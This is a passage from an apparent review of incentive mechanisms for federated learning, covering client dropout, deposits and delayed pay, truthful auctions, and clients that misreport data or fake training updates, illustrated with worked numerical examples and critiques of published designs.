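The main test of the algorithm used a neural network and two clients that classified two kinds of image. With ordinary averaging, a client left after about 130 rounds and accuracy fell considerably. With ADA-GD, neither client left and the model kept improving. This is encouraging because the network didn't satisfy the conditions of the proof, but the test had only two clients. The method also doesn't address power cuts or clients that leave because another buyer pays more.

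### Clients that would do better alone

Clients may also leave because the shared model is worse than their own. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with FedUCA, a method that changes how much weight each client gets in the average.

The server tells each client how much weight its update received in the combined model. The client can then subtract its update from that model, mix it back in at different weights and measure how well each mixture works on the client's own data. It sends the server a simple curve summarising the results, along with the lowest performance it will accept. The server looks for weights that meet as many clients' minimums as possible. If a client still stays out, the server reuses that client's last update.

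The server blends several sets of weights. Suppose one set would give a client 60% accuracy and another 70%, an average of 65%. If each increase in weight helps less than the last, an even blend of the two gives the client more than 65%. The server requires only the average to meet the client's demand, which leaves a margin for error. On CIFAR-10, using five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53%, though accuracy rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%.

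Across three image datasets, between 51% and 54% of clients took part under FedUCA, compared with fewer than 12% under ordinary averaging. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, FedUCA reached 66.9% accuracy and ordinary averaging reached 16.6%. Much of that gap arose because clients rejected a poor early model, which made the next one even worse. When Yashwanth and colleagues forced every client to take part for the first five rounds, ordinary averaging reached 47.7%. A short commitment at the beginning, by contract or deposit, might therefore achieve much of what FedUCA does.

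FedUCA assumes that clients report their demands honestly, although a client could exaggerate its demands to get more weight. Even when FedUCA performed best, almost half the clients were absent in a typical round.

### Pay held back until the end

A server can give clients a reason to stay by delaying their payment. GPS-AFL distributes rewards only after training ends and pays nothing for late uploads. Money that a client has earned but not yet received works like a deposit, except that the client builds it up through work instead of paying it upfront.

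Client C from the earlier auction earns 60 for work that costs it 50. Suppose training takes ten rounds, so C earns 6 and spends 5 in each. The table shows how much better off C would be finishing than leaving at each point. It also shows what happens if a power cut forces C out after nine rounds.

| When the server pays | Value of finishing at the start | Halfway | With one round left | Result of a power cut after nine rounds |
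|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 10 | 5 | 1 | gains 9 |
| Half every round, half at the end | 10 | 20 | 28 | loses 18 |
| Everything at the end | 10 | 35 | 55 | loses 45 |

Late pay gives C the strongest reason to stay near the end, when losing a client can do the most damage, according to Stricker and colleagues. But C also loses much more if it drops out by accident. A client that would lose all its pay in a power cut will ask for a higher price, unless the server adjusts its pay for that risk, as MRATR does. Paying half in each round is a compromise that may suit clients that can't afford to wait for all their money. Clients also have to trust the server to pay them, although a smart contract could hold the server's money without requiring a deposit from them.

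The same approach is hard to use when the reward is the model itself, because clients need the latest version to train it. By the last few rounds, they already have a model almost as good as the final one. ADA-GD avoids this by keeping the model slightly worse than each client wants.

At the start, C has earned nothing the server could withhold, so only a deposit would give it an extra reason to stay. But a client that leaves that early has contributed little, and the server still has most of the training left in which to replace it.

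## How large a deposit must be when some dropouts are accidents

A deposit must be large enough to deter clients from leaving on purpose. But clients that drop out by accident also lose their deposits, so honest clients will raise their prices to cover that risk. The best size therefore depends on how much a client can gain by leaving and how often accidents happen.

### The condition for staying

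Suppose the server owes a client a payment $P$ on completion, the client has put down a deposit $D$, and finishing the job will cost it another $c$. If it finishes, it receives $P + D$ and spends $c$. If it leaves, it gets nothing. It therefore stays if

$$P + D \ge c$$

The client's past spending doesn't affect whether it stays. If another buyer offers it a job worth $v$ after costs, and it can't do both jobs, it stays only if $P + D \ge c + v$.

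*Procurement Under Default Risk* (2009), a study of contractors that abandon projects, uses the same condition but counts everything a contractor would lose by defaulting, including its reputation. The required deposit is therefore 30 smaller for a client that values its reputation at 30 than for one that plans to disappear.

If the reward is the model itself, $P$ is the improvement still to come, and clients may have to wait a long time for it. Meghrazi and Parthasarathy (2026) found in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* that clients can do worse for hundreds of rounds than they would by training alone. They prove that strictly capping this shortfall from the start can drive contributions to zero, so their design guarantees clients a good enough model only after an announced grace period. A deposit might keep clients from dropping out during that period.

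### Bidding low and leaving

Without a penalty for leaving, a client that wins an auction can drop the work if it turns out to be expensive. This favours clients with uncertain costs.

Suppose a server needs one client and pays the winner the other client's bid. The reliable client's cost is 50. The risky client's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 80, and it learns which after the auction but before it spends anything. If it can drop out without penalty, its bid only has to cover the 40, because it will never do the job at 80. It bids 40 and wins, but half the time its cost turns out to be 80 and it drops out. Otherwise it finishes the job and receives 50.

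With a deposit $D$ and a payment $b$, the risky client gains $b - 40$ half the time and loses $D$ the other half, so it breaks even at $b = 40 + D$.

| Deposit | Risky client's break-even bid | Winner | What the risky client would do at that price if its cost were 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | risky client | leave |
| 5 | 45 | risky client | leave |
| 15 | 55 | reliable client | leave |
| 20 | 60 | reliable client | stay |
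| 40 | 60 | reliable client | stay |

Any deposit above 10 lets the reliable client win. With a deposit of 20, the payment and deposit total 80, so the risky client would finish whatever its cost. It then asks for its average cost, 60, and raising the deposit further changes nothing.

The risky client is sometimes the better choice. If the finished work is worth 100 to the server, the reliable client creates a net value of 50, and the risky one with free exit creates only 30. If the work is worth 55, the reliable client creates 5 and the risky one 7.5, because the risky client leaves when the job would cost 80, which is more than the work is worth. *Procurement Under Default Risk* credits the economist Daniel Spulber with a rule that covers both cases, that the penalty for leaving should equal the loss it causes. If the work is worth 100 and the server is paying 50 for it, the deposit should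 be 50. The client then finishes if its cost is below 100 and leaves if it is above. A larger deposit could make the client finish even when the work costs more than it is worth.

The loss is hard to know because it depends on the client's data and on when the client leaves, and researchers disagree about how timing affects it. *Carpe Diem* (2025) treats the early rounds as the most important to the final model and pays clients more for joining then, but Stricker and colleagues' simulations suggest that a late departure can do more harm.

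Bidders can exploit an auction that doesn't penalise default. Pagnozzi and Saral (2018), in *Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale*, describe an Australian sale of satellite-television licences in which a winner could default without penalty and the licence then passed to the next-highest bidder. Some bidders entered high bids they never meant to pay, along with lower ones. After a series of defaults, the licences sold for far less than the original winning bids, and one winner resold at a profit.

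### What accidents do to prices

*STAKESURE* (2024), a study of deposits on blockchains, points out that no protocol can establish who is at fault when participants go silent. It therefore concentrates on slashing deposits for provable violations, such as signing two conflicting records. A deposit meant to keep clients from leaving can't be limited to provable violations, because it has to penalise silence.

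Suppose a client always spends $c$ on training, then has an accident with probability $q$ and loses both its payment and its deposit. If it receives $b$ for finishing, it breaks even when $(1-q)b = c + qD$, or

$$b = \frac{c + qD}{1-q}$$

The table uses a cost of 50. An accident rate of 8% is the middle of the range Google reported for its phones, and 30% is one of the rates used to test *LightSecAgg*.

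| Chance of an accident | No deposit | Deposit of 20 | Deposit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 54 | 56 | 63 |
| 30% | 71 | 80 | 114 |

The deposit of 100 adds 9 to the reliable client's price and 43 to the unreliable one's. It therefore screens out clients that have many accidents, even though none of them meant to leave. To match the reliable client's price, the unreliable one would need a cost of 38 without a deposit and 14 with a deposit of 100. *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* (2017) finds the same pattern among electricity customers who agree to use less power when supplies are short. Under natural penalty schemes, a high bid is a sign of low reliability.

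The higher prices don't necessarily cost the server more. If the server offers the reliable client 63 and keeps any forfeited deposit, it pays 58 on average and collects 8 in deposits, for a net cost of 50. If a contract destroys forfeited deposits instead, the server's cost is the full 58.

The risk is much greater for the client, however. At a price of 63, it gains 13 if it finishes and loses 150 if it has an accident, so one accident cancels the gains from more than eleven successful jobs. A client that can't absorb such a loss will ask for more than the formula gives, or not take part.

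Accidents also weaken the deposit, because a client may stay and lose it anyway. If the chance of an accident during the remaining work is $q$, the condition for staying becomes

$$(1-q)(P + D) \ge c$$

With a payment of 50 and a remaining cost of 80, the deposit must be 30 if there are no accidents, 37 if the accident rate is 8%, and 64 if it is 30%. Clients who have the most accidents therefore need the largest deposits to keep them from leaving, and also lose the most money on them. Some honest clients may refuse to put down that much.

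### Spreading the risk over many rounds

Small, frequent penalties are easier to bear than one large one. *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised AI services, gives an example in which honest auditors make mistakes 30% of the time. They earn 6 for each segment of work they judge correctly and lose 8 each time on half of their mistakes, so their average net gain is 3 per segment. After a day of 1,440 segments, an honest auditor is almost certain to be in profit.

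A server could spread a deposit of 100 over 100 rounds, with 1 at stake in each. A client that misses 8% of rounds at random would lose about 8, and very rarely more than 15. A single 8% chance of losing the full 100 would produce the same average loss, but with far more variation. The worst rule is to take the whole deposit for any missed round. With even a 1% chance of an accident per round, only 37% of clients would get through 100 rounds without losing it. Qammar and colleagues' contract doesn't specify how many missed rounds count as leaving, so a client could lose its whole deposit for missing one.

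Dividing the deposit makes it less effective near the end. A client that leaves for good at the start still loses 100, but one that does so halfway through loses only 50. Withholding pay, which builds up over the same period, could make up the difference.

Another approach is to charge little for the first failure and more for later ones. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* does this to committee members that fail to respond, on the assumption that the first failure isn't deliberate. If the charges were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, for example, a client that missed one round would lose 1 and a client that missed five would lose 31, even if a single power cut caused all five. Both approaches work best if accidents are short and unrelated.

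### Asking clients how reliable they are

So far the server has had to choose the deposit without knowing which clients are reliable. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, designed a mechanism in which each client reports its cost $c$ and its probability $p$ of finishing. The server chooses the client with the highest $pV - c$, where $V$ is the value of the finished work (210 in their example).

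| Client | Cost | Chance of finishing | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Client 3 wins. Without it, the best the server could do is 110, by hiring client 2. Client 3 therefore receives 210 − 110, or 100, if it succeeds, and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected gain is

$$0.9 \times (100 - 60) + 0.1 \times (-110 - 60) = 19$$

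The server could collect the 110 beforehand as a deposit. It ends up with 110 whether or not the client finishes, so the client bears all the risk.

A client doesn't gain by exaggerating its chance of finishing. If client 1 claimed to be certain of finishing, it would win, but it would then receive 81 for success and pay 129 for failure. With its true chance of 50%, it would lose 54 on average.

The mechanism depends on payments from clients that fail. If clients had no costs and never had to pay, they would have nothing to lose by winning, so every client would claim to be certain of finishing. A client that has spent 50 on training loses something if it fails, but a phone owner whose costs are close to zero loses almost nothing. Because clients that fail must pay, the mechanism can guarantee only that honest clients won't lose money on average, and some will lose money on a particular job.

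Porter and colleagues note that their results also cover clients that fail on purpose. Client 3 is 210 better off if it finishes, because it receives 100 and avoids paying 110. The work is worth 210 to the server, so the mechanism has the same effect as Spulber's penalty.

The drawback is that the fine depends on the value of the work, not on the client's costs. If the work were worth 10,000, client 2 would win, and it would receive 1,060 if it succeeded and owe 8,940 if it failed, for a job that costs it 100. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that payments and fines may be very large, and say that they can be scaled down if the server can check clients' costs and actions afterwards. A server might be able to check a hospital's accounts, but it could hardly check a phone owner's electricity use and inconvenience.

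Clients may also be wrong about their own reliability. A hospital that has never joined a training project can only guess how often its system will fail. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the mechanism to also take into account other participants' experience of a client. This makes the best allocation slow to find. The method took less than a minute for 50 participants and six tasks but hours for 70 and eight, so it would need simplifying for thousands of phones.

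### Is a shared model a set of dependent tasks?

The mechanism works well for one task, or for several tasks whose values add up. Porter and colleagues prove that in two other cases, no mechanism can always be truthful, individually rational and efficient while ensuring that the server never loses money. In the first case, the tasks are dependent, meaning that nobody can attempt some of them until others are finished. In the second, the combined value of the tasks differs from the sum of their separate values.

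Ordinary federated learning mostly avoids strict dependence. Clients in the same round work in parallel, and Federated Averaging continues with whatever updates arrive. Each round needs the previous round's model, but not an update from any particular client. The exceptions are designs that can't continue without every client, such as *BlockFLA* and one version of *DeepChain*.

The combined value of several updates, however, is rarely the sum of their individual values. If clients have similar data, each extra update is worth less than the last. This is fairly harmless, because Porter and colleagues' mechanism pays each client no more than what it adds to the rest, and when data overlaps, those contributions sum to no more than the total value of the updates. The server therefore doesn't lose money on average.

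The server can pay more than the model is worth when clients' data is valuable only in combination. Suppose two hospitals have different kinds of scan, and a model is worth 1,000 with both and nothing with only one. Each hospital has costs of 100 and is certain to finish. Because both are essential, the mechanism credits each with nearly all of the model's value. It pays each hospital 900, so the server spends 1,800 on a model worth 1,000. This way of setting a deposit therefore fails for consortia with irreplaceable members, which have the most reason to want a deposit that stops members leaving.

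Porter and colleagues handle dependent tasks with a version that pays according to what everybody actually completes. Honesty is then a client's best choice only if the others are honest, and the server may still lose money. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, prove that a general form of the mechanism has this weaker kind of truthfulness only if participants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average result and not how widely results vary. A small clinic facing a fine of 8,940 is unlikely to be risk-neutral.

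### Letting clients bid on the deposit

A server could let clients compete over the penalty instead of asking them for probabilities. In *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2016) propose this for shared resources, such as laboratory equipment, that people book and then fail to use. Each person bids the largest no-show penalty they would accept. The highest bidder gets the booking and pays the second-highest bid if they don't show up.

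For federated learning, the server could fix the payment at $P$ and have clients bid deposits. The largest deposit a client would accept is

$$D = \frac{(1-q)P - c}{q}$$

With a payment of 80 and a cost of 50, clients with accident rates of 8%, 15% and 30% would bid deposits of 295, 120 and 20. The most reliable client wins and deposits 120, the second-highest bid. The server doesn't need to know clients' accident rates, and clients have no reason to lie because the winner's own bid doesn't set its deposit. But low costs can hide poor reliability, since a client with an accident rate of 30% and a cost of only 20 would also bid 120.

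People may also misjudge themselves. A phone's owner might expect to leave it plugged in every night and then not bother. In *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019), Ma and colleagues report no-show rates of up to 50% at free events and 20% at some prepaid ones, so having money at stake doesn't guarantee attendance. Their mechanism lets winners choose a higher penalty than the auction requires, to commit themselves to turning up. That helps people who know they are likely to give up, but it seems poorly suited to accidents, where a higher penalty only adds to the loss.

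### Renegotiation and better offers

The condition for staying assumes that the terms are final, but a client might threaten to leave unless the server pays more. Suppose the client's payment is 50, its deposit is 20 and its remaining cost rises to 80. It would lose 30 by finishing and 20 by leaving. If the work is worth 100 to the server, paying the client slightly more than 10 extra to stay leaves both better off.

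Waehrer (1995), in *A model of auction contracts with liquidated damages*, studied sales in which the winner can cancel and lose a deposit. When the two sides can renegotiate, raising the deposit doesn't help the seller. It usually makes no difference, but it hurts a seller who has some bargaining power and learns something about the winner from another source. This is probably because bidders adjust their bids for what they expect the deposit to cost them.

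This objection matters less if the server can't see clients' costs. *Procurement Under Default Risk* argues that every contractor would then claim its costs had risen, so the buyer can't sensibly reward such claims. The objection is stronger for a consortium whose members know one another's systems. Some designs even plan for renegotiation, as in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025), where the server learns about clients over several rounds and offers revised contracts that replace the originals only if both sides agree.

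Better offers from elsewhere are less of a problem for deposits. In *Deposit Requirements in Auctions* (2022), Che, Li and colleagues consider a sale in which the winner may later find the same item at a lower price. A larger deposit lowers bids, but the seller still gains by raising it until no winner would default. With two bidders, and with values and outside prices spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller does best with a deposit of 50 and a minimum bid of 33.

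Surprisingly, the required deposit is smaller when outside offers are better. Bidders who expect good alternatives bid less, so the winner has less reason to drop out. The model fits forward auctions most directly, because a buyer that wins a client might then find a cheaper one. It suggests that buyers should pay deposits too, which the forward auctions described earlier don't require.

But every default in this model is deliberate, so the seller can deter them all with a large enough deposit, and no winner ever loses it. When 8% of a server's phones lose their connections, the server can't use forfeited deposits to deter deliberate dropouts without also penalizing clients who meant to finish.

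### How people respond to a penalty

Pagnozzi and Saral also tested how real people bid when they face a penalty for defaulting. They had 96 students bid in pairs for an item whose exact value became clear only after the auction. In some auctions, the winner had to pay in full. In others, the winner could default by paying a penalty of 5% or 25% of the price, or resell the item to the loser.

| Rule | Average bid | Average price | Defaults | Seller's average revenue |
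|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment | 34.6 | 25.1 | none | 25.1 |
| 25% penalty | 34.2 | 25.1 | 8.8% | 23.2 |
| 5% penalty | 38.6 | 28.8 | 22.9% | 20.5 |
| Resale | 38.1 | 29.1 | none | 29.1 |

The small penalty led to higher bids, but so many winners defaulted that the seller earned the least. With the 25% penalty, people bid much as they did when they had to pay in full, although the theory predicted that some would bid more. A moderate penalty may therefore be enough to stop reckless bidding. The computer made winners default whenever that reduced their losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would deter people from choosing to default.

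Resale did best because the item went to someone who wanted it more. A client that can't finish could likewise hand its place to another client. This would be easier for a phone, which another phone may well be able to replace, than for a hospital with unique scans.

### Clients that cannot afford a deposit

*Procurement Under Default Risk* lists three conditions under which penalties and performance bonds (money a contractor forfeits if it doesn't complete the work) are unsuitable:

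- The buyer can't easily measure the contractor's performance or costs.
- The contractor is a small firm with little to lose.
- Enforcing the contract costs too much compared with what is at stake.

Phone owners meet the second and third conditions, and the server can't see their costs either. A smart contract makes enforcement cheaper, but a client still needs money for the deposit.

For small jobs that the buyer badly needs done, the paper's alternative is to pay enough that nobody wants to leave and choose the winner by lottery. Suppose ten clients each have a cost that will turn out to be 40 or 80, with equal chance. The server charges each client 2 to enter and pays the winner 80, so the winner finishes whatever its cost. After collecting 20 in fees, the server pays a net 60, the average cost. With more clients, the fee is smaller. But a lottery makes sense only if the clients are about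 equally useful, and people might resent paying for a chance to work.

An outside company could also guarantee the work. US law requires such guarantees on larger federal contracts, but they are much less common elsewhere, especially for small firms. An insurer could cover a clinic's deposit for a premium, but the clinic would then have little reason to stay unless the insurer could recover the money from a clinic that left deliberately. The insurer could compensate the server for a missing update but couldn't supply the clinic's records.

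A deposit favours rich clients as well as reliable ones, because even clients that can raise the money don't all pay the same for it. If a server holds a deposit of 10,000 for six months, a hospital that would have earned 4% a year on its savings gives up 200, while a clinic that has to borrow at 20% a year pays 1,000. The clinic must add the difference to its bid, although it may be just as reliable as the hospital.

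A deposit will shut some clients out altogether. The system Dong and colleagues describe removes any client that can't put down the required stake. The model then loses that client's data, and the loss may not be random. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that if clients representing minority populations drop out of a healthcare project, the model may work poorly for those groups. A deposit those clients can't afford would have the same effect before training begins, and as with dropouts, the damage may not show up in the test scores.

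Deposits can start small and rise for clients that have dropped out before. Pagnozzi and Saral note that timber auctions in Washington State require a deposit of 10%, or 25% from bidders that have previously defaulted. This approach works only if clients can't easily replace their identities, and it treats clients that dropped out by accident the same as those that left on purpose.

A server could also waive the deposit for a clinic whose records nobody else has, but that is the client it most needs to keep. Delayed pay may suit the clinic better because it requires no cash upfront.

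## Whether clients' bids and work can be believed

Deposits and delayed pay give clients a reason to finish, but a client that finishes may still have lied about its costs or data, or sent an update without doing the training. Many federated learning auctions come with a proof that they are truthful, but usually in a much narrower sense than the everyday meaning of the word.

### What a truthfulness proof covers

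Wen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *FLMarket*, give a typical proof. Their server ranks clients by a score for their data divided by their bid. It goes down the ranking and accepts a client with score $u$ and bid $b$ if

$$b \le \frac{R}{2}\cdot\frac{u}{U}$$

where $R$ is the budget and $U$ is the total score of the clients accepted so far, including this one. It stops at the first client that fails. Their example has a budget of 140.

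| Client | Score | Bid | Highest bid that passes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 70.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 38.2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 45 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 17.1 | loses |

(The paper prints 11.4 and 13.6 for the first two payments because it rounds too early.)

The proof has two steps. A lower bid never turns a winner into a loser, and every winner receives its critical payment. Together these mean that no client gains by bidding anything other than its true cost, whatever the others bid. But the proof takes several things for granted:

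- The client's cost is the only thing the server doesn't know. A client's chance of finishing, for example, would be a second private number.
- The auction takes place once.
- Clients care only about their own pay and costs, and each bids alone.
- The winners do the work.

### Auctions that pay winners their own bids

In *FMore* and other auctions that pay winners what they bid, clients ask for more than their costs, so no one can prove that clients will bid their true costs. The auctions' designers instead look for an equilibrium, a bidding rule that no client gains by abandoning as long as the others follow it.

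Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Auction Based Clustered Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing System*, group clients with similar data and hold an auction in each group. If the $K$ lowest of $N$ bids win, they say a client with cost $c$ should bid

$$b = \frac{1}{N-K+1} + \frac{N-K}{N-K+1}\,c$$

The paper describes bids as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but under its formula no bid is below $1/(N-K+1)$. The derivation makes sense if costs are uniformly distributed instead. The paper also defines a winner's gain as its bid minus its cost, but in the simulations the bid is a share of the round's profit. The two definitions agree if that profit is set to 1.

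The formula is correct for one winner, where it matches *FMore*'s simplest case, but wrong for more than one, because the derivation puts a client's chance of winning at $(1-c)^{N-K}$. For three clients and two winners, that gives $1-c$. The correct chance is $1-c^2$, because a client loses only if both rivals are cheaper.

Under the formula, a client with no costs bids 1/2 in this case. If its two rivals follow the formula, that bid always wins and gains 0.50, while a bid of 2/3 wins eight times in nine and gains 0.59 on average. The client should therefore abandon the formula. In the standard equilibrium it bids 2/3, which is also what it would receive on average in a truthful auction, where the higher of its two rivals' costs would set its price.

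| Clients | Winners | Bid at zero cost, published formula | Bid at zero cost, standard equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The error may not have affected the experiments. These used 100 clients, ten winners per round and ten kinds of image, so if the server formed ten groups, each had one winner. But a server that used the formula to budget for five winners out of ten would badly underestimate how much clients will ask for.

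### Lies about data and availability

Even in a truthful auction, clients can gain by lying about things other than their costs, such as how much data they have. Suppose client 2 in the *FLMarket* example invents enough data to double its score from 6 to 12, and the other scores stay the same. Its payment doubles from 13.5 to 27. Its inflated score also uses up so much of the budget that client 3, which has the best data, no longer passes the test. The server ends up with clients whose real scores total 11 instead of 31. This doesn't contradict the proof that the auction is truthful, because client 2 still has no reason to lie about its cost.

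*FLMarket*'s scores depend on how many examples of each kind a client holds, and rare kinds count for more. Each further example of a kind adds less to the score, and examples beyond the average client's number add nothing. The most profitable lie is therefore to claim a moderate number of rare examples, which may also be hard to disprove.

Wen and colleagues assume that clients won't do this because the server would soon catch them. *FMore* also assumes that clients don't overstate what they have, as do Jiao and colleagues. By contrast, the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes clients that exaggerate their data and computing power to get selected, and others that overstate what they used in order to claim higher rewards.

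Exaggerated availability is easier to deal with, because the server can detect a missing update. Zhou and colleagues' auction doesn't pay a client that misses a round it offered to join. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (Cong, Weng and colleagues, 2020) takes the same approach to the amount of data a client can supply. Each client reports its cost and capacity, and if it can't deliver what the server then asks for, it pays a penalty large enough that exaggerating is never worthwhile.

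This extends the proof to a second private number, but only if honest clients never fail by accident. Cong and colleagues also treat measuring data quality as a separate problem. That problem is harder, because a server can count updates but can't look at a hospital's records to check the labels.

### When today's bid affects tomorrow

A server will often hire from the same group of clients again. In the earlier reverse auction, client A bid its true cost of 20 and received 60. Suppose the server stores that bid and next time pays A at most 5 above it. A's gain then falls from 40 to 5. A would have done better to bid 55 the first time, because it would still have won at a price of 60 and the later limit would also have been 60.

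Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits*, study clients that learn together which of several options works best, such as which article to recommend. In earlier schemes, a client could get more money by claiming a higher cost. Wei and colleagues' protocol removes this incentive with critical payments. They prove truthfulness separately for each round of communication and leave open whether a client could gain by planning several rounds ahead.

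Planning ahead can help if the server learns clients' quality during training. *FedAB* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combines a truthful auction with a combinatorial multi-armed bandit, a method for repeatedly choosing several options whose quality is unknown at first. Xiao, An and colleagues had proposed a similar combination for recruiting people to collect data with their phones, in *CMAB-based Reverse Auction for Unknown Worker Recruitment in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2021). They noted that most earlier methods either assumed the server already knew workers' quality or couldn't ensure that workers reported their costs honestly.

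A bandit method has to try clients it knows little about and then favours those that do well. A client's bid affects whether it is selected, and therefore what the server learns. Suppose a server needs one client in each of two rounds, ranks clients by estimated quality divided by bid, and makes critical payments. Client A's cost is 35 and client B's is 40, and both start with an estimated quality of 1. If both bid their true costs, A wins both rounds, is paid 40 each time, and gains 10 in total.

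Now suppose A suspects that B's data is poor. A deliberately loses the first round by asking for 45. The server hires B, discovers the poor data and cuts B's estimated quality to 0.5. In the second round, A could win at any price up to 80, so it receives 80 and gains 45. A profits from losing the first auction even though each auction is truthful by itself.

The server could prevent this by setting aside some early rounds in which it chooses clients without looking at their bids and pays them all a fixed price high enough for each to accept. It would estimate quality only from those rounds and never use old bids to set later prices. Bids would then have no effect on later rounds, so the proof that clients bid their true costs would hold again. However, the server would have to buy some work from clients with poor data, and it wouldn't notice if a client's quality changed later. A client could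 also work hard during the test rounds and do less afterwards.

### Clients that want the finished model

A standard proof assumes that a losing client gains nothing. But many organisations want the model themselves, and they may care whose data goes into it. Suppose client C, whose true cost is 50, is a hospital with patients similar to client D's. The model is worth 30 more to C if it includes D's data instead of C's own. C gains 10 if it bids honestly and wins, but 30 if it bids 65 and D takes its place.

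Cong and colleagues address this by combining two methods from economics. For clients as suppliers, they use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. It pays each client its cost plus whatever its participation adds to the total benefit after costs. If a client's data costs 20 and raises the model's value from 100 to 130, the client receives 30. (A further adjustment, which doesn't depend on the client's own report, keeps the total within budget.)

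When clients will also use the model, the server can get them to report truthfully what it is worth to them by using a result from the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. The result applies when one client's valuation gives information about another's. Suppose a fraud model is worth either 100 or 60 to each of two banks, and there is an 80% chance that both banks have the same valuation. If the server charges each bank what it says the model is worth, a bank that values it at 100 can save 40 by claiming 60. To prevent this, the server can require any bank that claims 60 to accept a bet. The bank receives 15 if the other bank also reports 60 and loses 60 if the other reports 100. On average, a truthful bank breaks even on the bet, while a lying bank loses 45, which is more than the 40 it saves.

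In theory, the server can therefore charge every client the model's full value. Client C would then have no reason to care about D's data, so its reason for bidding 65 would disappear. But an honest bank that values the model at 60 would pay 120 for it one time in five. If the chance of matching valuations were 60% instead of 80%, the bet would have to pay at least 80 if won and cost at least 120 if lost. The server also has to know how the valuations are related, which seems unlikely in a new consortium.

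Two of the paper's other assumptions matter for consortia. Cong and colleagues assume that a client's behaviour as a supplier is independent of its behaviour as a user, so they don't rule out a client that lies about both its costs and its valuation. They also assume that each client's data adds less value as others contribute more, which excludes the earlier example of two hospitals whose scans are valuable only together. But they assume too that clients create at least as much value together as they do separately. Taken strictly, these last two assumptions mean that the combined value must equal the sum of the separate values. If two clients' data is worth 10 and 20 alone, one assumption makes the combined value at most 30 and the other makes it at least 30.

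*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) assumes that the server knows what each example costs a client, but that the client's mix of data is private. Each client wants the model to reach a certain accuracy on its own data, but would prefer that the other clients do the work.

They show how much more data one client may need when another free rides. Suppose 98% of one clinic's scans are of type A and 2% are of type B, and the proportions are reversed at a second clinic. If each contributes one scan, the two scans have a 96% chance of covering both types. If the second clinic contributes nothing, the first needs about 50 scans on average to find its first B.

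The proposed solution is to pay each client what its contribution costs, plus or minus a constant that doesn't depend on its report. The client's profit is then fixed, so it cares only about whether the model reaches its target. Honest reporting guarantees that the model will, so the client gains nothing by lying. This restores truthfulness about the data mix, but only if costs are known. If a client could claim a cost of 3 per example when the real cost was 2, it would make an extra 1,000 on 1,000 examples.

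Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, for two clients and under certain conditions, no other payment rule based on contributions is truthful when the server uses an approximate method to decide how much each client should supply. The rule generally needs outside money, although the constants can be set so that clients cover part of the cost.

A simpler response to free riding is to sell the model. In a design by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, clients can train, buy the finished model or do without it. If the model's price is $p$ and the reward for training is $r$, a client with cost $C$ prefers training to buying when

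$$r + p \ge C$$

A client whose training costs 50 needs a reward of only 20 if it also receives a model priced at 30. Buyers' payments help fund the rewards. In tests on real hardware, the design raised social welfare by up to 352% compared with earlier designs and cut the platform's extra incentive costs by up to 93%, though typical gains are presumably smaller. The design also gives clients a reason to fake their participation, because a client that only pretends to train receives the reward and the model without paying for either the training or the model.

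### Updates without training

A deposit alone doesn't stop a client from pretending to train. Suppose client C has deposited 20 and will receive 60 for work that costs 50. If it trains, it gains 10. If it sends back the model it received, with small random changes to disguise it, it gains almost 60. Unless the server can tell real updates from fake ones, the client gets its deposit back either way, so raising the deposit makes no difference.

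A fake update can do more damage than a missing one. In the earlier averaging example, the new value was 3.5, or 2.75 without the largest client. If the old value was 1 and the largest client returns it unchanged, the new value is only 1.7, because the server gives the fake update 60% of the weight for 600 examples the client may not have.

Fakes are especially hard to spot in asynchronous training, where the server doesn't wait for slow clients. Old updates are normal there, so a stale one doesn't stand out. In *OPTION* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues try to make free riding unprofitable in this setting. Clients pay a fee each time they download the model and earn a reward when they upload an update. The fee is meant to be at least as high as the cost of producing the update. The server can't make clients disclose that cost, so it estimates the cost from how much the model's accuracy improves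 on test data.

In simulations with 80 clients, *OPTION* produced 24% more updates than the next-best pricing method. The table shows the shared model's accuracy on two sets of photographs.

| Method | Approach | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OPTION* | fees and rewards | 85.3% | 41.0% |
| OIMAF | rewards for asynchronous training | 81.1% | 36.9% |
| FRAD | detects free riders from contributions and reputation | 78.4% | 24.5% |
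| ANALYTICS | payments balanced against accuracy | 72.2% | 31.6% |

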